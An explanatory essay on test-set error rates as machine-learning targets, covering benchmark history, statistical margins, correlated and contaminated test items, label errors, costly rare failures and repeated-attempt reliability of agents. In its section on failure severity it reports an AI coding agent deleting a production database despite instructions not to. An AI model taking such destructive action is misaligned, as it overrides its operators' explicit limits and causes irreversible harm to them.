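# Error rates on fixed test sets as machine-learning targets, and what they say about safety in deployment

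## What is a per-example error rate, and how did it become the standard target?

In machine learning, people build a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To judge a model, its builders usually run it on a test set, a fixed collection of examples kept out of the fitting, then count its mistakes and divide by the number of examples. That fraction is the per-example error rate, and one minus it is the accuracy. Researchers have ranked models this way since the late 1980s, and many scores that AI companies publish for chatbots and software agents still have the same form. People now also use models where a mistake can injure someone, such as on roads and in hospitals. How much a low error rate on a test set shows about safety there depends first on what the rate measures.

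### A spam filter and its three piles of email

Suppose an engineer wants a spam filter and has 10,000 emails that a person has labelled "spam" or "not spam". The engineer shuffles the emails and splits them into three sets. The first 8,000 are the training set, which an algorithm uses to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers fit the labels well. The next 1,000 are the validation set, which the engineer uses to choose between versions of the filter (a larger or a smaller model, a longer or a shorter training run). The last 1,000 are the test set, which the engineer doesn't use until all the choices are made. If the finished filter mislabels 30 of these, its test error rate is 3%.

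The sets have to stay separate because a program can easily fit its training emails too closely. One that stored every training email with its label would make no mistakes on the training set but would be useless on new emails. Validation error is also misleading, though less so, because the version that did best on those 1,000 emails probably owes part of its lead to luck.

In symbols, write $x_i$ for the $i$-th test email, $y_i$ for its label and $f$ for the filter. The error on a sample of $n$ emails is

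$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) \neq y_i\},$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The engineer can compute this. What the engineer would like to know is the true error, the chance that the filter gets a fresh email wrong:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(X) \neq Y\}\big] = \Pr\big[f(X) \neq Y\big].$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are an email and its label drawn at random from a distribution, a source described by how likely each input is. Nobody can observe the true error directly, because that would take an endless supply of labelled emails from the source.

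The 0-or-1 count is one of many ways to score predictions. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) start from a general loss function, a rule that scores how bad each possible prediction is, given the true outcome. They call the average loss over the distribution the risk, and the average over a sample the empirical risk. A loss function could assign fifty times more loss to hiding a job offer in the spam folder than to letting an advertisement through. The error rate is the average loss when every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct prediction a loss of 0.

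### The assumption that links the test to the world

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for a model's error rate on 1,000 old emails to indicate its error rate on new ones. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). And there must be enough examples for the sample average to be close to the true one. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, but the margins of error are then wider.

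The i.i.d. condition is hard to meet. If 200 of the test emails are copies of one newsletter, the filter will get all of them right or all of them wrong, so they count as roughly one example and the test set is effectively smaller than 10,000. If all 10,000 came from one firm's staff in March, the true error in the formula is the error rate for that firm's mail in March. Hardt and Recht suggest trying to imagine a random sample of spoken English sentences; it is not obvious what population the sample would come from.

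Dataset builders sometimes ensure that the condition holds. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits released in 1998, came from US government data in which Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups' digits before splitting them again into training and test sets. This made sense for comparing algorithms, but it also removed from the test the difficulty that a digit reader would meet on moving from one group of writers to another.

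### Why training minimises something else

Training almost never minimises the error rate itself. Training algorithms mostly work in small steps, shifting each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. A small shift usually leaves the count of mistakes unchanged, because an email goes from wrong to right only when its score crosses the filter's cut-off, so the algorithm can't use the count to choose a direction. Minimising the count exactly is also NP-hard even for simple linear rules, as Hardt and Recht point out, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

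So engineers minimise a smooth substitute for the 0-or-1 loss, called a surrogate loss. The usual one is cross-entropy. The model outputs a probability for each label, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. If the correct label gets probability 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.51 it is 0.67, at 0.49 it is 0.71, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. With two labels, the 0-or-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 as the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, while cross-entropy rises only slightly.

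Error rate and average cross-entropy can rank models differently. Suppose two filters each label ten emails. One gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 every time, so it makes no mistakes and has an average cross-entropy of 0.67. The other gives the correct label 0.99 on nine emails and 0.40 on the tenth, so its error rate is 10% but its average cross-entropy is only 0.10. Theory sometimes connects a surrogate to the error rate, but Hardt and Recht write that practitioners mostly use surrogates as a rule of thumb and check by trial and error. The error rate is therefore a target more for researchers than for the training algorithm, since people use it mainly after training to decide which model to keep, publish or build on.

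### From punch cards to ImageNet

The practice of scoring models on common data goes back to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits by 50 writers and stored them on punch cards. According to Hardt and Recht, the two then tested Woody Bledsoe's recognition method and published disappointing results. Bledsoe asked for the cards and used the characters from 40 writers for training and those from the other 10 for testing, which may have been the first train-test split. The error rate was about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, got 41.7% with the same split, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%. In an informal trial, human readers got 15.7% of the characters wrong. Perhaps fewer than twenty copies of the data ever circulated, and the practice faded.

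It came back because of concerns about funding. By the mid-1980s AI had delivered less than it had promised, and American agencies had grown wary of paying for it. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed to restore confidence through stricter evaluation. In a speech-recognition programme that began in 1986, Wayne had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) create and maintain shared datasets, and judged the funded teams by their results on them. One of these datasets was TIMIT, which contained about five hours of speech in 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers, divided into training and test parts. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives similar credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM, who promoted what Jelinek called the Common Task Framework, in which teams work on the same task with shared data and a single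 scoring method.

Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who worked through the period, called the resulting projects "glamour-and-deceit-proof", because funders could watch a number fall from year to year. Church recalls that researchers who had at first objected to taking a test twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They were hill climbing, which means making a small change, keeping it if the score improves, and repeating. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later.

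David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, collected small datasets and put them online in 1987 as the UCI repository. This gave machine learning researchers shared data on which to test new algorithms and compare their results with earlier ones. MNIST did the same for images. In February 1999, its informal leaderboard ranged from 12% error for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. The best methods now have an error rate of about 0.13%.

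ImageNet made the error rate famous. The competition version, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, used roughly a million photographs in 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. In 2012 a deep neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat every rival by a wide margin, and most of the field changed direction within a few years. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fall in ImageNet error at 26% to less than 3% as deep learning replaced older methods. (The competition's headline figure was top-five error, which counts an image as wrong only if the true label is missing from the model's five best guesses. What counts as a mistake is always somebody's decision.)

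Neural networks had been around for decades by then, and many researchers had dismissed them. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, report a view among colleagues that the field had lacked any way to check whether neural networks were a good idea. They think shared benchmarks helped neural networks win acceptance. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, recount that interest in neural networks had earlier shrunk, partly because simpler methods called support vector machines matched them on the digit tests of the 1990s. A test set can show which method is better on that test set, but people readily assume the result holds more generally.

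### Hardt's account of why it worked

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces benchmarking to "one simple trick". Researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything they like with the training set, and compete to build the model that ranks highest on the test set. Hardt also calls competitive testing the "iron rule" of the field. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that, under this rule, a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best previous score.

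Fixed test sets are appealing partly because they make methods easy to compare. Once a benchmark's creators have chosen the task, gathered and labelled the data and fixed the scoring rule, anyone with a computer can test a new idea against all the old ones in an afternoon. In other sciences, each laboratory commonly gathers its own sample by following a published procedure. Barocas and colleagues argue that this would make comparison hopeless in machine learning, because even very careful attempts to repeat a procedure shift the scores by more than the methods differ.

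The freedom to train a model by any method also matters. Nobody has to justify the method theoretically, or even know much about the subject. Between 2006 and 2009 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' ratings, and received 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. The data were just a large grid of customers and films, and knowing about cinema turned out not to help. Because the leaderboard determined who was ahead, outsiders could win without a university post or a journal's approval. *More than Marketing?* (2024) makes a similar point about the early IBM and DARPA tasks, whose clear goals made the field easier to enter.

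Hardt does not think any of this was good statistics. Textbooks told researchers to lock the test set away and use it once; they put it on the internet and used it thousands of times. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and admits that their success is an observation in hindsight. Computing power and the supply of data were growing over the same years, so the history cannot show how much of the progress competition caused. Hardt's explanation of what did work is narrower and, I

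mageNet's fame notwithstanding, has little to do with the error rates themselves. What carries over from one dataset to another is the order of the models. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot out of noisy web images, as unlike ImageNet as they could make it apart from its size, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs finished in the same order. Their accuracies do not carry over in this way, even between similar datasets.

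That was good enough for research, because researchers choosing between two designs only need to know which is better. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release also needs to know its error rate, and the rate measured on a test set often doesn't hold in deployment, even when the ranking does.

Researchers have criticized the method for nearly as long as it has existed. At a conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta attacked the UCI repository for letting people publish dull papers about tiny improvements. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review, cites a later version of this criticism from Koch and Peterson, who argue that if only record accuracy leads to prestigious publication, the safest course is to refine methods that already work.

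### The same fraction in today's scores

The common scores for language models are still averages of zeros and ones, although these models learn mostly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text, and users can give them almost any task. The measure used for testing need not match the loss used for training.

| Score | One example | Counts as 1 when |
|---|---|---|
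| Accuracy | A question with a known answer | The model's answer matches the key |
| Pass@1 | A task, often in programming | The model's single attempt passes the checks |
| Refusal rate | A request | The model declines it |
| Unsafe-behaviour rate | A staged scenario | A grader finds that the model did something unsafe |

MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, is a typical accuracy test. Subtracting a model's accuracy from 100% gives its error rate, the same measure used for the spam filter. Hardt notes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that technology executives have recited their companies' MMLU results to shareholders.

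Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves on one attempt. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the model's chance of solving task $i$ is $p_i$, the expected pass@1 is the average of the $p_i$. A score of 80% could come from a model that always solves eight tasks in ten and never the other two, or from one that has an 80% chance of solving each task. Users of the first model can avoid failures if they know which tasks it never solves, but the second model may fail on any task.

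Whether a high refusal rate is good depends on the requests. Developers want it high on requests for help with a poisoning and low on questions about household bleach, so a single figure over a mixture of the two means very little. The share of scenarios with unsafe behaviour comes closest to measuring safety, but it also fits the i.i.d. assumption least well, because test designers generally invent the scenarios rather than draw them from real use. An unsafe-behaviour rate of 1% on invented scenarios therefore can't be read as one unsafe act per hundred conversations.

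Even a perfectly measured error rate leaves out three things that determine how much harm a system does: exposure, severity and horizon. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as queries, hours, miles or tasks. At 3% error, the spam filter makes 3 mistakes in a hundred emails and 30,000 in a million. Severity is how much harm a failure does, but the formula adds 1 for either a lost newsletter or a lost letter from the hospital. Horizon is the length of a task or period of operation over which the system must not fail. For an agent working through hundreds of dependent steps, the horizon is much longer than one example.

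## What does a test-set score establish, and how firmly?

The spam filter mislabelled 30 of its 1,000 test emails, but on another 1,000 emails from the same source it could easily have made 24 mistakes, or 37. Statistical methods can bound how far the measured rate is likely to be from the true one, but the bounds hold only if the examples are i.i.d., the labels are correct and the test had no influence on the model. Real test sets often fail at least one of these conditions, and the usual error bar doesn't account for that.

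### How far luck can move a score

The simplest guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, a general result in probability theory. For $n$ independent examples and a model that its builders fixed before the test,

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \geq \varepsilon\,\big] \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The left side is the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by $\varepsilon$ or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin for 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$. With 10,000 examples the margin is 0.0136, so the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

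Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible error rate, so it has to allow for rates near 50%, where the number of mistakes varies most from sample to sample. Rare errors permit a tighter margin. The number of mistakes follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes repeated tosses of a lopsided coin. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true rate, is then

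$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{R}(1-\hat{R})}{n}},$$

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

| Measured error on 10,000 examples | Hoeffding margin | Binomial margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.4 points | ±1.0 point |
| 3% | ±1.4 points | ±0.33 points |
| 0.1% | ±1.4 points | ±0.06 points |

A margin of 0.06 points is more than half the 0.1% error rate in that row, which is based on only ten mistakes. A more careful calculation puts the true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. Someone choosing between image classifiers can ignore that range, but it matters for estimating how many people a system will injure, because the top of the range means more than three times as many injuries as the bottom.

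Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every language-model score, which developers seldom did at the time. The standard-error formula works well for thousands of questions but understates the uncertainty on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed this by simulating tests of models whose true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, even on a 20-question test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from about 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20.

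Randomness in language models' answers also adds luck to their scores. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing such tests, one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results helps up to a point. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from hopeless to trivial, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

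### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials of a system and sees no failures. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true one may not be. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

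The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 trials the bound is 0.3%.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate. They gave the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact form for smaller groups, which puts the bound at 14% for 20 patients with no complications.

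The 0.3% bound means that a system failing 0.3% of the time would still pass a 1,000-trial test without a failure one time in twenty, so we can't rule out that system with 95% confidence. It doesn't mean that the failure rate is 0.3%, or probably close to it. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, all without a failure.

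### Questions that pass or fail together

These calculations treat every example as an independent draw, so they overstate the evidence when examples are related, like the 200 copies of one newsletter. Many test sets contain related examples, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one piece of software.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much test scores vary when many of the problems share a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100-problem tests for one small language model from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval had almost the same width in both cases, and for the ten-template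 tests it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much this increases the variance of a score. If a test takes $m$ examples from each source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two examples from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For the maths templates $\rho$ was about 0.74, which gives a factor of 7.7, so the 100 problems gave a score about as precise as 13 independent problems would have.

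The effect is often smaller. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository have much less in common than variants of a template, and Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Reading tests are in between. Miller recommends a corrected formula, the clustered standard error. On DROP, a test with many questions per passage, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error.

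The correction needs a reasonable number of sources, because a test drawn from one repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu addressed this by estimating the correlation from other data and widening the intervals to match, which brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

Dependence between trials weakens the result of a test without failures just as much, and is harder to notice. Suppose the 1,000 clean trials were ten variants of each of 100 prompts, and that variants of the same prompt always pass or fail together. The developer then has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

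### Many attempts at one test set

Both Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three assume that the test wasn't used to choose the model. Suppose a developer builds twenty versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, tests each on 1,000 fresh trials and releases one that passes every trial. The developer would report an upper bound of 0.3% on that version's failure rate "with 95% confidence", even though there was a 64% chance that at least one version would pass every trial by luck.

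When the developers fix all the candidate models in advance, a wider margin is enough to account for testing many of them. On 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's margin is 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 points if it must hold for 1,000 models at once. The error can be much larger if people use earlier scores to build later models. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a yes-or-no test with 10,000 questions, reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, and then takes a majority vote among the 1,000 sets on each question. The combined answers will score about 60% on the test but 50% on new questions, an error of 10 points that comes entirely from using the scores to decide which sets to reverse.

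Researchers had reused ImageNet and other popular test sets for years, so there was reason to fear that models had been overfitted to them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, looked for such overfitting in 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but see their scores on the private part only at the end. A model that had benefited from repeated looks at the public scores should do worse on the private part.

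This mostly didn't happen. Even among the top entries, where the danger is greatest, the gap was typically under one percentage point. The contests with large gaps usually had very small test sets or a split that wasn't random, as in one that used brain recordings from only seven people. The most sensitive statistical check did find more gaps than chance should produce, so reuse may have done a little harm. A one-point gap hardly matters when comparing classifiers with 20% error, but it would matter a great deal to a developer trying to show a failure rate below 0.3%.

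### The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) carried out a more laborious check the same year. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images in ten categories, by going back to the original sources of the pictures and following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Then they ran existing models, covering about a decade of research, on the new images.

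Every model did worse on the new test sets, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Random sampling error can't explain the ImageNet drops, because the new test set had 10,000 images and a margin of error of at most one point.

The order of the models hardly changed, though. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, ranked 64th on both ImageNet test sets. The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy. If reuse of the old test sets had caused the drops, these models should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest record of earlier scores to learn from. Each point of accuracy gained on an old test set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new set for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

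Recht and colleagues put the blame on slightly harder images. For ImageNet they had asked online workers which candidate photographs showed a given object, and they built three test sets that differed in how often workers had to have picked a photograph for it to qualify. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the set closest to ImageNet in this respect, 3 points lower on an easier set and 2 points higher on the easiest. All three came from the same pool of photographs and all had correct labels. A choice that most readers of a results table would never hear about moved the scores by 14 points, ten times Hoeffding's margin. (Inputs in real use can differ from a test set far more than this.)

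The experiment couldn't rule out that reuse had lowered every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount. The Kaggle study is stronger on that point because its random splits keep the two parts equally difficult. Together, the two studies are good evidence that reuse does much less damage than it could in theory.

Why reusing a test set inflates scores so little is less clear. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers build on a result only when it is a clear improvement, which limits how much they learn from the test set. They also suggest that ordinary training methods produce only a narrow range of models. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021) point to a related explanation, that image models make many of the same mistakes. Testing a thousand of them is therefore far less likely to produce a misleadingly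 high score by chance than testing a thousand unrelated models. None of this protects against a person or an automated search that deliberately exploits the scores, as in the majority-vote trick.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, unlike reuse, happens when test questions, perhaps with their answers, get into the training data, so that a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. The Kaggle competitors never saw the correct labels for their test sets, but language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many test sets are public, so the reassuring results on reuse don't carry over.

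If a model gets 20% of unfamiliar questions wrong but has memorised the answers to 40% of a test, its measured error will be about 12%. With 10,000 questions, the 95% binomial margin is about 0.6 points, so the interval runs from roughly 11.4% to 12.6% and excludes the true rate of 20%. Adding more questions, with the same share memorised, would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 20%.

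Contamination can also distort rankings, because language-model developers each gather their own training data and one model may have been trained on far more of a test than another. Entrants in the ImageNet competition, by contrast, mostly trained on the same images.

The obvious remedy is new or secret questions, but these cost money, so the tests tend to be small. LiveBench, which its makers update often, had an average of 55 questions per task when Bowyer and colleagues wrote about it. For a model with 80% accuracy, 55 questions give a margin of error of about 11 points. Changing the names and numbers in old questions is cheaper and makes memorised answers useless, but many variants of a few templates add little independent evidence, as the GSM-Symbolic results showed.

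### Wrong answers in the answer key

A score also depends on whether the labels are correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, and for most of the sets had five online workers check every flagged example. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By that standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and 6% in ImageNet. When experts spent longer on a sample of ImageNet pictures, including some the algorithm hadn't flagged, the ImageNet estimate rose to nearly 20%.

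MNIST was the cleanest of the ten test sets, with 15 doubtful labels among 10,000 digits. That rate of 0.15% is slightly above the best methods' error rate of 0.13%, so a still lower error rate could come from reading digits better or from matching incorrect labels.

Correcting ImageNet's labels left the ranking of 34 models essentially unchanged, but on the mislabelled images alone the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at reproducing the labellers' habitual mistakes. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%, a level that a company's own data could well reach.

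Bad labels can also hide real failures. By early 2025 many developers regarded the older language-model tests as finished, since the best models scored around 95% and people attributed the remaining errors to faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), using samples from fifteen such tests. They read every question that at least one of several models had got wrong, corrected any mistaken answer keys and removed questions that made no sense, such as one in which ten cattle stalls became twenty halfway through. On most of the tests, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent errors.

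The other errors were real mistakes by the models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2 after the cleaning, and none of the 24 model versions answered every question correctly. Some of the failures followed a pattern. For example, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Those models are now old, but the same thing could happen with any test that people stop examining once scores reach 95%. The cleaning itself may have missed faults, because nobody reviewed a question if all the models agreed with a wrong answer.

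### "A beats B" and "A fails less often than x"

People use test scores to support two kinds of claim, and the evidence is much stronger for comparisons such as "model A beats model B", because many sources of error cancel out. Suppose two spam filters run on the same 1,000 emails, where filter A makes 30 mistakes and filter B makes 45, and 25 of the emails fool both. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the difference is 1.5 points with a margin of error of 1.7, so it could be luck. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead. The 25 shared mistakes then cancel out, leaving 5 emails that only A got wrong and 20 that only B got wrong. The difference is still 1.5 points, but the margin of error shrinks to 1.0, so A is probably better.

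Wrong labels and unusually hard images also tend to affect both models, which helps explain why the replication studies reproduced the models' rankings but not their accuracies. The main exceptions are problems that affect the models unequally, such as contamination of one model's training data, or label mistakes that one model reproduces more often than the other.

"Model A fails less often than x" is a claim about one model, so the errors it shares with another model don't cancel out as they do in a comparison. The 25 emails that fooled both filters don't affect which filter is better, but they make up most of A's failures. If one of them was a hospital letter of a kind that every filter hides, comparing filters would never reveal the problem. The quality of the grading also matters more than it does in a comparison. If the person or program checking 1,000 independent trials notices only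 half of all failures, a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%. If the grader never notices a certain kind of failure, the test puts no limit on how often it happens.

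## What does an average over examples leave out?

Suppose the spam filter's error rate really is 3%, measured with correct labels on a huge test set. Someone deciding whether to rely on the filter would still want to know how much damage its mistakes do, which emails it gets wrong, and whether anything warns of a mistake. Two filters with the same 3% error rate could differ greatly on all three.

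### Half the errors, fifty times the cost

Take two systems that process orders for a shop. System A gets 1% of orders wrong, and each mistake costs one dollar to put right. System B gets only 0.5% wrong. Most of B's mistakes also cost a dollar, but one in a hundred costs 10,000 dollars. The expected cost per order is the error rate multiplied by the average cost of an error:

$$\text{A: } 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01 \qquad\quad \text{B: } 0.005 \times (0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000) \approx 0.505$$

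B makes half as many mistakes and costs about fifty times as much.

Adding up costs instead of counting mistakes may not reveal this. B's expensive mistake accounts for 99% of its expected cost but happens only once in 20,000 orders, so a test of 10,000 orders has a 61% chance of containing none. B would then appear to cost about half as much as A. By the rule of three, the shop would need to test about 60,000 orders to have a 95% chance of seeing the expensive mistake at least once.

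Somebody also has to choose the costs, whether they go into a test score or a model's training loss. Rough figures are sometimes enough. A is better here whenever the rare mistake costs more than 101 dollars, so the choice of system is the same whether it costs 5,000 or 10,000. But there is no agreed price for a missed cancer, and two reasonable people could choose prices that favour different systems.

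Expected cost is also an average. One loss of $10,000 adds as much to it as 10,000 losses of $1, which makes sense for a large insurer but not for a shop that would close after a single $10,000 loss. When the harm is irreversible, people often want a separate limit on how often it happens.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious real-world failure in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An ordinary test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) would count this as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer.

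### Which inputs go wrong

An overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates on different groups of inputs:

$$R = \sum_g w_g R_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of inputs in group $g$ and $R_g$ is the error rate on that group. A small group can have a terrible error rate without much effect on the total.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 test emails came from hospitals. The filter hid 10 of them and mislabelled 20 of the other 980, so its error rate is 50% on hospital mail, 2% on the rest and 3% overall. The engineer then builds a new version that hides 15 of the hospital emails but mislabels only 5 of the others. The overall error rate falls to 2%, but patients are worse off because the error rate on hospital mail rises to 75%.

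The mix of tasks in a test determines how much each kind counts toward the average. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer-service work for an online shop and an airline. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded on 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. The simple average of the two is 48.2%. Weighting them by the number of tasks, 115 for retail and 50 for the airline, would give 53%. Both averages overstate how well an airline could expect the agent to perform.

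An average can also hide that the kind of work models do best changes with the length of the task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave 396 tasks to ten open models and awarded partial credit for unfinished work. On the shortest tasks, the models scored 0.90 in software engineering and 0.74 in document processing. On the longest, they scored 0.44 in software engineering and 0.71 in document processing. Someone who knew only the average over all the tasks couldn't tell which work not to give the models.

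Reporting each group separately helps, but small groups give weak evidence. With 10 mistakes in 20 hospital emails, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 30% to 70%. Someone also has to think of the group. One could divide emails by sender, language, length, topic or any combination of these, which gives far more groups than there are test emails, and some will look bad by chance.

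### The same task eight times

An average can also hide whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones from run to run, so two agents with the same pass@1 score can differ in this way. τ-bench is well suited to measuring this difference. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a particular request, and the agent has to handle it by talking to the customer, following the company's written policy and changing records in a database. A program then checks that the database matches the one correct result and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. Running the same task again produces a different conversation.

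Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds on $c$ of $n$ attempts at one task, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic checks can pick out the attempt that worked. A shop can't issue a refund eight times and keep the best one.

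GPT-4o's result on the retail tasks lies between two extremes with the same average:

| Agent | Succeeds on one attempt | Succeeds on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves 61% of tasks and never solves the rest | 61% | 61% |
| Has a 61% chance on every attempt at every task | 61% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, as measured | 61% | about 25% |

If GPT-4o had an independent 61% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve $0.61^8$, or about 2%, of the tasks on all eight attempts. Its actual rate was about twelve times higher, so its failures must have clustered in particular tasks. The clustering was only partial, because if GPT-4o had always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the rate would have been 61%. One pattern that fits both the 61% average and the actual rate is that GPT-4o always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved each of the others a little under half the time.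 Yao and colleagues also found more failures on tasks that required more changes to the database.

Khanal and colleagues ran each task three times and likewise found that raising the single-attempt success rate to the power $k$ gives the wrong answer. They attribute the error to assuming that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. Differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to cause this error, even if repeated runs of any one task are independent.

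If an agent always fails on the same requests, trying again won't help, and the same customers will run into the failure every time. If the failures vary from one attempt to the next, a second attempt often works, but two customers with identical requests may get different answers. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five, which could expose the airline to legal claims.

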